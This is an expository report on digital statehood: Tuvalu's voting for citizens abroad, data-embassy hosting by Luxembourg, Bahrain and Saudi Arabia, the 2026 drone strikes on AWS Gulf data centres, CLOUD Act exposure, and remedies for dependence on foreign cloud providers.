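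Residents may object to being outvoted by citizens abroad. When Samoa let citizens overseas register to vote, opponents complained about government by "outsiders", according to the Pacific news association PINA. One member of parliament said 107,000 eligible voters lived in New Zealand. The objection is strong while most laws govern people on the islands, but it would no longer apply if everyone had left. A state could change the rules in stages, perhaps starting with one or two seats for citizens abroad.

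Ancestry alone is a weak test for joining the electoral roll. Solomon Islands lets people register where they have ancestral ties, and in 2019 voters who had switched constituency made up about 15% of the roll. Candidates reportedly paid people to switch. If Tuvaluans in Brisbane could register for any grandparent's island, candidates might buy votes in the same way. Tuvalu could record one permanent island for each family and ask voters abroad to renew their registration every few years. People whose registration lapsed would remain citizens but could not vote until they renewed it.

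Australian law applies to a Tuvaluan who steals a car or divorces in Brisbane. Section 86 lets Tuvalu's parliament make laws that apply abroad, but Tuvalu could enforce few of them in Australia without Australia's help. Tuvalu could still decide who is a citizen, settle disputes that both sides bring to it voluntarily, and set conditions on money it pays out. If two cousins claimed the same share of fishing revenue, a Tuvaluan court could enforce its decision by telling the treasury whom to pay.

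Tax is harder, because courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's taxes. The United States taxes its citizens worldwide, but it can pressure foreign banks to help. Eritrea charges emigrants 2% of their income and has refused services to people who do not pay. In 2011, the UN Security Council told Eritrea to stop using threats to collect the money. Tuvalu could require a tax certificate for passport renewal, but many emigrants will have Australian passports and no need to renew their Tuvaluan ones.

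A modest membership fee would be easier to collect but would raise little. If 5,000 adults paid A$200 a year, Tuvalu would receive A$1 million, just over 1% of the aid Australia planned to give it in 2024–25. Fishing licences and investments would have to pay for most of the state. Citizens abroad might then vote mainly on how to share income they had not contributed to.

### What Tuvalu has decided

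When Tuvalu launched its digital nation in 2022, it promised that the project would help it govern its diaspora, Global Voices reports. The government announced a blockchain-based identity system, with a target date of 2023. Citizens would use it to vote, register births and marriages, and obtain digital passports, according to Nationality for All's *Digital ID Overview*. Like the blockchain at Estonia's data embassy, the system could reveal tampering, but an official would still have to decide whether a baby in Auckland had a Tuvaluan parent.

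Tuvalu has no law on digital identity and no data protection law, and it has not joined the two UN conventions on statelessness, according to Nationality for All's *Tuvalu Law*. The country's technology policy mentions digital identities and the key infrastructure they need, but the system is not running. A future law would have to provide for people who cannot produce a birth certificate, especially if a digital identity became the only way to reach the state.

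St Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, gives some idea of how long it takes to set up a digital identity system. It signed an agreement with Taiwan in December 2022 and received the finished system on 25 November 2026, according to SKNVibes' *Government Marks Completion of Phase One at eID Handover Ceremony* (2026). Taiwan supplied the equipment and software and helped to train staff. The country has yet to open the office that will hand out cards.

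Tuvalu's parliament could allow people abroad to vote by post or online without amending the constitution. Section 92 bars people who cannot attend a polling place in person from voting "except as prescribed", and section 93 leaves residence rules to ordinary law. Parliament has not allowed such votes, and International IDEA's *Voting method* lists Tuvalu as having no external voting.

Tuvalu's government began reviewing its election laws in 2025 after frustration with the previous year's election, according to PINA's *Tuvalu launches major electoral reform ahead of 2028 polls* (2025). The government promised consultations on every island, but the announcement does not mention citizens abroad. Up to 280 Tuvaluans a year can now move to Australia, or up to 5,600 over 20 years, not counting births or returns.

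If the whole population had to leave before the law let people abroad vote, Tuvalu could soon be without a working parliament. Parliament dissolves automatically four years after its first sitting, and an election must follow within three months. With nobody able to vote, the cabinet would stay on only as a caretaker and could not make major policy decisions or sign significant contracts. Those contracts might include the one for hosting the state's servers.

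## Which countries host other states' data, and what can go wrong there

A government that wants a copy of its registers abroad can sign a treaty with the host state, use a law that the host has passed for foreign customers, or rent space from a cloud company. Renting is the easiest, but Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned in Allan's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (2026) that backups in another country's cloud region remain "entirely subject to the host nation's courts, laws and warrants". A treaty or law can shield the data from the host's courts, but it can't protect a data centre from drones. In March 2026 Iran attacked data centres in two Gulf states, one of which had been offering foreign governments this kind of legal protection.

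### Monaco's copy in Luxembourg

Luxembourg signed its second data embassy treaty, with Monaco, on 15 July 2021. According to Luxembourg.public.lu, a working copy of Monaco's state cloud now runs at Bissen in central Luxembourg, nearly 700 kilometres from the original.

Luxembourg's treaty with Monaco resembles its treaty with Estonia but is much more detailed on some points, according to Luxembourg's *Avis du Conseil d’État* (2022). Monaco's servers get immunities similar to those of a physical embassy, although the Vienna Convention does not apply to them. A separate lease between the two states sets out further obligations.

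The Conseil d'État also mentions a minimum distance of 150 kilometres between the site and Monaco's territory. Luxembourg is about 82 kilometres long, so a state that wanted two foreign copies that far apart would need a second host country.

### Bahrain's law for foreign customers

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) sets common rules for any foreign company or government that rents computing in an approved Bahraini data centre, so Bahrain does not need to negotiate with each one separately. The customer's home law applies to its data, and its home courts have exclusive jurisdiction. If a court in Rome orders the provider to hand over an Italian customer's files, the provider must send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of the order. Once the order is final, the Italian court can ask Bahrain to enforce it, and Bahrain must do so.

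Under Bahrain's decree, Bahraini police could not lawfully demand an Italian customer's files on their own authority, but the decree does not mention entry to the building, so it does not keep them out of the server room. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg does bar local police from entering. A guest state could negotiate a similar treaty with Bahrain, since the decree allows extra protection.

Bahrain's cabinet decides which countries and data centres the decree covers, and it can remove any of them by publishing a regulation. The protection then lasts another 120 days, compared with 24 months under Estonia's treaty. That is enough time to copy the data, since a 1-gigabit line can carry about 1.3 petabytes in 120 days, far more than most states' main registers hold. But finding another host, agreeing on immunities and testing the new site could easily take longer. Moving to another of the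 same provider's data centres would not help, because removing one from the decree removes them all.

Nobody could use Bahrain's law for at least a year, because the cabinet had to approve countries and data centres first and had approved none by March 2020, according to the law firm Al Tamimi's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Bahrain has since announced "data sovereignty" for several partners, often during official visits. It gave Italy these rights when Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni visited in January 2025 (Information & eGovernment Authority of Bahrain, *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers*, 2025). Malaysia followed in May 2025 (TradeArabia, *Malaysia granted sovereignty over Bahrain cloud subscriber data*). Cyprus signed a memorandum on 27 January 2026, and Bermuda received the same rights days later. Bermuda is a British territory and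 not a state, but the decree also covers territories with their own laws.

These announcements mostly refer to "subscribers' data", and the grant to Saudi Arabia concerned data held by Saudi companies, according to The Daily Tribune's *Saudi Arabia given sovereignty over subscriber data*. The announcements do not show that any government keeps its registers in Bahrain.

### Saudi Arabia's draft and two Indian proposals

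In January 2026 Bahrain's finance minister could still say that no other country had a data embassy law (Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law* (2026)). Saudi Arabia had proposed one on 14 April 2025, when its communications regulator opened a month's consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law. Despite the title, the draft would not regulate AI. It would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi Arabia under their own laws, in three kinds of hub:

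- A guest country alone would operate a Private Hub, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains. This is the closest to Luxembourg's model.
- An outside company would operate an Extended Hub under shared oversight.
- An approved provider would run a Virtual Hub for foreign customers, whose home country would have jurisdiction, much as in Bahrain.

The short descriptions of the last two come from TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law*, a vendor's blog post that praises the draft. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by spring 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and there has been no public sign of approval since, so no state can rely on it yet.

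India has explored putting a data embassy in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Singapore has looked at placing one in GIFT City, a financial district in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nighat's *Data embassies*, an August 2026 article in Internet Policy Review, described both ideas as still being explored. Nighat calls Bahrain and Saudi Arabia "sovereignty-sellers" because they want to earn money and influence by hosting other countries' data rather than protect their own.

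| | Luxembourg's treaties | Bahrain's decree | Saudi draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose law applies to the data | The guest's, with immunity from Luxembourg's authorities | The customer's home law | The guest's or customer's home law |
| Who may enter | The guest; Luxembourg only with approval or in an emergency (Estonia's treaty) | No special limits | Depends on the final law |
| Who may end it | Either state, with 24 months' notice (Estonia's treaty) | Bahrain's cabinet, with 120 days' further protection | Depends on the final law |
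| Known state users | Estonia and Monaco | None confirmed | None |

### The drone strikes of March 2026

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Its UAE region had three. Early on 1 March 2026, at the start of a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones began hitting AWS sites in the Gulf. They struck two of the UAE zones directly, and another drone damaged a facility in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and fire suppression caused water damage, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

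Iran's strikes on AWS data centres in Bahrain and the UAE disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*). AWS said that government bodies also relied on the affected services (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026), but it is unclear which public services stopped. Nighat adds that airports and the stock market closed. The war could have closed both even if the data centres had kept running, so the closures are poor evidence of the effects of losing them.

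AWS reported another disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, and in April a second zone failed there, which took the whole cloud region offline. On 30 April the company said that repairs in the UAE would take several months. Some customers' systems in the UAE still worked, but AWS advised everyone to move, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*.

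On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it had permanently lost any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, as Markovic reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Work on the other two UAE zones continued, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

By then most customers were running in other regions. They had restored backups or copied whatever they could still reach, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS leaves customers to arrange their own remote backups. A government that had kept the only copy of its land register in Bahrain would have lost the whole register.

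Bahrain's memorandum with Cyprus was 33 days old when the first drones struck. It gave Cypriot courts authority over Cypriot data in Bahrain, but this does not help if the servers are destroyed. There is no public evidence that any Cypriot state data was in the damaged buildings.

Bermuda's case shows even more clearly that a distant host can introduce new risks. Bermuda is more than 10,000 kilometres from Bahrain, so no hurricane could destroy both its original data and a copy kept in Bahrain. But the copy would have been exposed to Bahrain's enemies. Iran targeted Gulf states that host American bases, and its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. A guest state therefore has to consider the host's alliances and the provider's other customers, neither of which it can control.

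### Why two copies can fail together

Ordinary disaster plans assume that a cloud region will lose only one zone at a time. The drone strikes on the UAE took out two of the three zones at once, so those plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A state register spread across the three zones that needed a majority of its sites connected would have stopped accepting changes, even though the third zone was not hit.

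Suppose each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed by a disaster in any given year. If a state has two sites with unrelated risks, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that half of each site's risk comes from a regional war that would destroy them both. The chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high. A third site in the same region hardly changes that figure, because the war would destroy it too. A third site elsewhere, with an unrelated 1% risk, would cut the chance of losing all three to about 1 in 20,000.

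The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground would lower the risk to each centre, but the centres would still depend on the same regional cables and power supply and face the same enemies.

### Other ways to lose a host

A host country can also change its mind in peacetime. A new government might dislike the cost of hosting a foreign state's servers, or want better relations with the country threatening that state. Bahrain's cabinet could then withdraw protection on its own, while a new government in Luxembourg would inherit the country's treaty obligations.

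The host country can itself be conquered. Poland's government in exile settled in France in 1939 and had to escape to London when Germany defeated France the following June. A government fleeing like this today could not take a running data centre with it, so it would need a second copy already in place in another country.

A third state may put pressure on the host. In 2021 China blocked Lithuanian exports after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name. Lithuania did not back down at the time, but another host might decide that hosting a foreign state's servers was not worth a trade war. Friendly states apply pressure too. EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US secretary of state told American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to a US law on access to data stored abroad.

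A cut cable can make data stored abroad unreachable, even though the data is intact. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable, and the repair took five weeks. If Tonga had kept its live population register in Australia, its offices at home would have needed a satellite link to use it. A second cable helps only if it takes a different route. Two companies' cables may run through the same strait or land at the same beach, where one anchor or bomb could cut both.

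Losing recognition is the greatest danger for an exiled government. Britain hosted Poland's exiled government during the Second World War, but in July 1945 Britain and the United States switched recognition to the Soviet-backed government in Warsaw. The exiles lost their embassy in London. If Britain had been hosting Poland's registers, it would probably have given Warsaw control of them. Bahrain's decree carries a similar risk because, under it, Bahrain enforces orders from the "competent" authorities of the customer's state. If that state were occupied, Bahrain would have to choose between rival governments, as Luxembourg would.

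### Choosing hosts

A government can compare possible hosts in five steps:

1. Start with allies that would probably keep recognising an exiled government even when it became inconvenient. Put the immunities and a long notice period in a treaty.
2. Check the distance from home and from every other copy. A gap of 150 kilometres may be enough for a flood, but it is no protection against long-range drones.
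3. Trace the power supply and the full route of every cable. Contracts with two companies do not guarantee two separate routes.
4. List the countries that might attack or threaten the host for reasons of their own. Look for military bases nearby and for military customers in the same data centre.
5. Take the sites in pairs and ask what single event could make both unusable.

The first and fourth steps often conflict, because allies tend to have the same enemies. Luxembourg is a distant ally of Estonia, but it houses NATO's procurement agency. In a wide war with NATO, Russia might attack both countries. A neutral host such as Switzerland would be a less likely target, but it might be less willing to defy Russia on behalf of an exiled government.

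Estonia could keep its live registers in an allied country, since they are harder to hide from the host, and store an encrypted backup in a neutral one.

Tuvalu has more reason to worry about depending on one patron than about a missile strike. Australia is the obvious first host. New Zealand would be a sensible second because it has its own power grid and courts and is over 2,000 kilometres from Sydney. But while people still live on the islands, they might reach both copies of the data through the same cable out of Funafuti, unless officials had arranged Starlink as a backup.

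Gartner expects at least 15% of countries in volatile regions to have formal data embassy agreements by 2029, according to Davison's *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (2026). Luxembourg already hosts data for Estonia and Monaco. If most newcomers chose it too, one long blackout there could leave a dozen governments without access to the copies of their data held abroad.

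## Dependence on foreign cloud companies and their governments

Even if a state chooses a safe and friendly host, a third government may have some power over its registers. If Estonia rents computing from Microsoft in a Dutch data centre, Dutch law applies to the building, but Microsoft must also obey American law. Estonia would also be exposed to Microsoft's own decisions and to breakdowns of its machines.

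### Four kinds of dependence

A state that relies on a provider faces four separate risks:

- Disclosure: a government orders the provider to hand over data. The service keeps running, and the state may not know.
- Shutdown: a government orders the provider to stop serving the state, usually through sanctions.
- Withdrawal: the provider decides for itself to leave, restrict its service or raise its prices.
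- Failure: the service stops because of a software fault, a power cut or, as in the Gulf in March 2026, a drone.

Cloud companies have withdrawn services from government customers too. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Price rises are more common. In November 2023 Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one machine do the work of several. It stopped selling permanent licences, and some customers then reported bills several times higher.

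Each risk matters more for some registers than others. The main danger for Estonia's State Gazette is shutdown, because its contents are already public, while for a list of conscripts it is disclosure.

### What the CLOUD Act covers

In 2013 American drug investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether stored in the United States or abroad.

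A US court can order a cloud company to hand over data that the company does not own, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). If Estonia kept a register on Azure, it would still own the register, but a US court could order Microsoft to hand over a copy if Microsoft had access to it.

The Act applies to companies, including some European ones, that sell communication or computing services to the public and fall under US jurisdiction. A European provider's American subsidiary must hand over any customer data it controls, which can include data its parent holds in Europe, as Inside Privacy (2019) explains. Choosing a French or German company therefore reduces the risk of disclosure only if no part of its business in the United States can reach the data.

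Suppose that American prosecutors want the files of one e-resident from an Estonian system on Azure:

1. They persuade a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a particular crime. The warrant must describe what they are looking for, so they cannot ask for the whole register. For files that a company only stores or processes for a customer, the statute also allows a weaker court order or a subpoena, as long as the government notifies the customer.
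2. They serve the warrant on Microsoft. Justice Department policy is to ask the customer first where practical, but this is advice to prosecutors and not part of the Act.
3. Microsoft tries to redirect them to Estonia and tells Estonia about the demand, unless a judge has forbidden it. Such bans generally last up to a year.
4. Microsoft can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant.
5. If it loses, it hands over what it has. The Act does not oblige it to decrypt anything.

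Microsoft's chances in court depend on which country's law the disclosure would break. The CLOUD Act lets providers challenge an order if they reasonably believe that the target is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure could break another country's law. But that country must have a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) reports that only Britain and Australia have one in force, and that talks with the EU and Canada have stalled.

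For data held in the Netherlands, Microsoft would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which courts show respect for other countries' laws. It would generally have to show that it had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict and that it would probably face severe penalties abroad. Tuvalu might do slightly better if it used an American company's servers in Sydney, because an Australian law against the disclosure would count under the Act, though a Tuvaluan one would not.

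These orders seem to be rare. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* says that 0.008% of the law enforcement demands the company receives lead it to disclose business customers' content across borders, and that none of these disclosures involved a public-sector customer. But when French senators asked Microsoft in June 2025 whether it could guarantee that such data would be kept from the American government, its representative said that it could not. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) treats that answer as settling the argument, although it establishes only what Microsoft can promise, not how likely an order is.

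Prosecutors are unlikely to use the CLOUD Act to obtain data from most registers. One who wants to know who owns an Estonian company can look it up or ask the Estonian government. Espionage is probably the bigger worry. Intelligence agencies do not depend on the CLOUD Act, and a 2008 surveillance law let them direct American companies to help collect foreigners' communications without a separate warrant for each person.

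### Whether a hosting treaty binds the provider's government

A data-embassy treaty binds the host state but not the cloud provider's home state. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg, for example, requires Luxembourg to stay out of Estonia's server room but would not bind the United States if the provider were American.

Estonia owns the servers and licences it uses in Luxembourg, which is its best protection there against American court orders. No American provider controls the data, so prosecutors have nobody to serve with an order. Estonia loses that protection for any system it runs on Azure or Amazon Web Services, even if it signs a treaty with the country hosting the data centre. It could still argue before an American judge that its state archives are immune, but it has preferred not to be the first to test that argument.

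Bahrain's decree leaves a wider gap because it was written for customers of commercial clouds. Bahrain would treat a Cypriot customer's files on Amazon's servers there as subject to Cypriot law. But a US court could still order Amazon to produce them, and Amazon could not object through the CLOUD Act's procedure because Bahrain has no agreement under the Act.

A state could ask Washington for a treaty that treats its hosted registers as inviolable archives. No state appears to have one.

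Sanctions are another problem for a government in exile. After Russia annexed Crimea, the United States banned American companies from serving the peninsula, and in early 2015 Apple, Google, Amazon and PayPal cut off people there, most of whom Ukraine still regarded as its citizens. If Russia occupied all of Estonia, similar sanctions might forbid Amazon from serving anyone in the country. Lawyers from Baker Botts warn in Bloomberg Law that sanctions could affect even a data embassy in a country not under sanctions. The exiled government would need an exemption as soon as the sanctions took effect.

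### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court, in The Hague, tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. The order initially named only the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person without a licence.

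That May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself.

The two accounts agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account because of the sanctions. They differ over whether Microsoft acted alone or as part of a process that involved the court, and Microsoft's statement does not make clear who closed the account. They also describe different customers, Khan, who lost his email, and the court, which kept its service. That distinction would offer little protection to a state if Washington sanctioned its whole government.

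In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend their cloud services. A lawsuit might give those governments weeks or months to move their services elsewhere, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost. The International Criminal Court in The Hague decided not to rely on such promises, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

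A provider may also stop service before anyone has clearly ordered it to. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. A domestic court can help in this way only if the provider has staff or assets in the country, so this remedy might work for Estonia but probably not for Tuvalu.

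### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX sent Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of the invasion, and the army, hospitals and local governments soon depended on them. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, to extend coverage to Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused. His biographer first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this. In February 2023 SpaceX's president said the company had also taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

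Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had gone further in late September 2022 and ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including part of Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if the report is wrong, a private citizen had decided where an army at war could communicate. He could do so because his company controlled the satellites, though no treaty or Ukrainian law gave him that role.

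Ukraine has also faced the other risks with Starlink, except disclosure. In October 2022 it emerged that SpaceX had told the Pentagon it could not keep paying for the service indefinitely, and the Pentagon later signed a contract. Reuters reported that in early 2025 American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off while pressing for a deal on its minerals. Musk denied this. On 24 July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including at the front.

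Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else offered comparable coverage. Tuvalu at least has its cable.

### The dispute over American law in 2026

On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a memo to defend the CLOUD Act. The State Department has not released the memo, but Reuters saw it, and press accounts of it include TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out* (2026). Diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign governments. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), they are to argue that American law has safeguards such as judicial review, that many other countries claim similar powers, and that nobody should equate the Act with China's data laws.

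The first two points are largely accurate. The Justice Department lists Australia, Belgium and Norway among the countries that can order companies to produce data held abroad. But the comparison leaves out where governments keep their data, and few governments outside Norway keep their registers on Norwegian companies' servers.

Rubio objects to rules that could shut American providers out of public contracts, and he named two in Europe. One of them, France's SecNumCloud certificate, is already in force. EconoTimes reports that it lasts three years, with annual audits, and requires legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the EU. A single non-European company may own no more than 24% of a certified provider, and all non-European companies together no more than 39%. American technology can still qualify. In December 2025 France certified S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software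 and is a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales. This arrangement reduces the risk of disclosure, but S3NS still needs Google's updates.

Rubio's other European target, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, is still a draft and does not yet restrict anyone. The European Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, and EU governments aim to adopt it in the last quarter of 2027. It would set common criteria for sovereignty and let public bodies use them when they buy cloud services.

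Some critics think such rules make data less safe. Lawfare's *Two Visions of Digital Sovereignty* argues that an earlier EU plan to require "immunity to non-EU law" would have increased cybersecurity risks. This is plausible where a local provider has fewer security engineers than Amazon. For a land register, where tampering is worse than exposure, better security may justify the risk of disclosure under an American warrant.

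The November memo was at least Rubio's fourth such directive in a year. In a July cable, he had told diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch" after Washington briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced AI models. "There is no government 'magic button,'" the cable read, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same episode. Washington can use sanctions and export rules to order individual companies to stop providing services, and they generally obey, but it has no single means of shutting off every service at once.

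### Sovereignty washing

In August 2026 Nighat argued that data embassies may be "sovereignty washing", which makes dependence on foreign companies look like independence. She pointed out that Microsoft had helped test Estonia's model and that Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia had supported the country's government cloud. Saudi Arabia's plans rely on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. She also used Grohmann and Costa Barbosa's term "sovereignty-as-a-service" for the way large technology companies redefine sovereignty as a product they can sell. Google has promoted data embassies to small countries since at least 2022, when Meyer (2022) described them as a good use of the cloud in *How data embassies can strengthen resiliency with sovereignty*.

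The argument is stronger against the Gulf offers than against Estonia. A government that rents from Amazon in Bahrain gets a favourable local law, but an American company still holds the government's data and can switch off the service. In Luxembourg, Estonia runs its own servers. If Dell stopped dealing with Estonia, the servers it had already bought would keep working, and Dell would have no data to hand over. Estonia would run short of spare parts and security updates over months or years, which is a milder kind of dependence. Nighat's list treats buying equipment and renting a service as the same thing.

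Her criticism does apply to the newer part of Estonia's plan, because the treaty with Luxembourg protects less as Estonia runs more services on Azure and Amazon.

Supporters of data embassies can reply that no small state could supply all of this itself. Advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from one Dutch company. Even the EU, with about 450 million people, cannot reduce its reliance on American technology in the short to medium term without dealing with American providers, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026). *Beyond Borders* notes that unreliable electricity makes it difficult for some African countries to keep their data at home.

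A state may also value survival over independence. Ukraine sent its registers to American companies in 2022 because Russian missiles were a more urgent danger than American warrants. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* makes a similar case for sites abroad that can keep a whole administration running. The institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud company Oracle, so it is not a neutral adviser on whether states should buy more cloud services.

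Ukraine's decision to move to foreign clouds was right for 2022, but the emergency does not justify every later contract, and Ukraine now wants its main capacity at home. A state that moves to foreign providers in a hurry should probably plan from the start how it will leave them.

### Six remedies

Each remedy deals with only some of the four risks:

| | Disclosure | Shutdown | Withdrawal or price rise | Failure |
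|---|---|---|---|---|
| State holds the keys | Removes it for stored copies | No help | No help | Adds a way to fail |
| Encryption during processing | Reduces it for live systems | No help | No help | No help |
| Two providers | Makes it slightly worse | Helps if they answer to different governments | Helps | Helps |
| Portable software | No help | Shortens the outage | Helps | Shortens the outage |
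| Open-source code | No help | Removes the licence problem | Removes the licence problem | No help |
| Long notice | No help | No help | Delays it | No help |

**Keys held by the state.** If officials encrypt a register before they upload it and never give the provider the key, the provider can give only scrambled files in response to a warrant. A provider that has the key can hand that over too. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Hands US Gov't Encryption Keys*, reports that Microsoft gave the FBI keys it held to three laptops in a fraud case in Guam.

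The equipment is cheap. A device that stores keys securely costs from under $1,000 to tens of thousands of dollars. Spending $100,000 on several of them at two sites would cost about $8 for each of Tuvalu's 12,000 people, or 8 cents for each of Estonia's 1.3 million. But a live register needs constant access to its key. If Tuvalu kept its only key server in Funafuti and lost its connection, a register in Sydney might stop as well. A second key server in New Zealand would prevent that if somebody there could look after it.

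**Encryption during processing.** Some processors can keep a live register's memory encrypted while it answers queries, a method called confidential computing:

1. The processor creates a key that stays inside the chip and uses it to encrypt the memory of the state's program. The provider's staff cannot read it.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for.
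3. The state's own key server compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it releases the key to the register.
4. The program decrypts entries and answers queries inside the protected memory.

The state then has to trust the chip's maker, usually Intel or AMD, both American. In autumn 2025 researchers defeated protections on both companies' chips with a device that cost about $50 to build and sat between the processor and its memory. They needed physical access to the machine, which the provider or the host's police could get. Confidential computing is therefore a good defence against a curious administrator but a weaker one against a determined government. It slows most programs only slightly. The expertise it requires is a bigger drawback, because the fingerprint changes with every software update and a mistake can lock the state out of its own register. Estonia could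 manage this itself, but Tuvalu would probably need a contractor.

A second cloud provider helps when the first one breaks down, as Microsoft did in November 2026 in an outage that TechCentral described as historic. It also lets the state switch if prices rise. But Microsoft and Amazon are both American, so using both does not protect Estonia from a shutdown ordered in Washington. It needs a European company or its own machines for that. Each extra provider is also another company that a court can order to disclose data.

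The main difficulty is staffing, and Tuvalu would find it harder to recruit engineers than to pay them. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which means at least five full-time engineers once holidays and illness are included. Five people are one in 2,400 Tuvaluans, a share equivalent to about 540 people in Estonia. Two quite different clouds could need two such teams. At A$100,000 each, five engineers would cost A$500,000 a year, less than 1% of the aid Australia planned to give Tuvalu in 2024–25.

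**Portable software.** Software built around one cloud company's tools is much harder to move to another provider than data is. A state can avoid this problem by using standard databases, keeping scripts that rebuild the whole system automatically, and practising the move once a year, though it gives up some convenient tools. Estonia would have to rewrite many older systems, which could take years. Tuvalu has very few systems so far, so it could require portability from the start at little extra cost.

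Estonia is also protected by the EU's Data Act, which limits how long a cloud provider can delay a customer who wants to switch and abolishes switching charges from January 2027. Tuvalu would have to negotiate such terms itself.

**Open-source code.** Anyone may run and change open-source software, so no company can cancel the licence. X-Road, the system that connects Estonia's registers, has been open source since 2016, and Tuvalu could use it without a fee. Tuvalu would still need people to install security fixes and somewhere to run the software, and it should keep its own copy of the code. In 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where much of the world's open-source code is kept, restricted accounts in Crimea and Iran because of American sanctions.

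**Contracts with long notice.** A contract can fix prices and require two years' notice, as Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg does. This directly addresses the risk that a provider withdraws, but not the risk that its government orders a shutdown. A provider will not promise to break its own country's law, and most contracts excuse it from providing service when the law forbids it. Long notice also costs money, usually through a commitment to keep buying. A company might agree to special terms for Estonia because having it as a customer is good advertising. Tuvalu would buy too little to bargain alone, but it already sells tuna fishing rights jointly with other Pacific states and could try buying computing the same way.

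A state does not need all six remedies for every system. CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* suggests that a private or national cloud may be right for very sensitive data, while other data can stay with the large providers.

Tuvalu may be small enough to avoid much of this dependence. Even at 10 megabytes a person, enough for scans of several certificates, its population register would take up 120 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The government could run it on two small servers of its own, one in Funafuti and one in its high commission in Wellington, with encrypted copies in a commercial cloud. No company could then read the register or switch it off. Two or three people would need to know how to repair the servers, and at least one would have to live in New Zealand.

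## Public services that run on AI models

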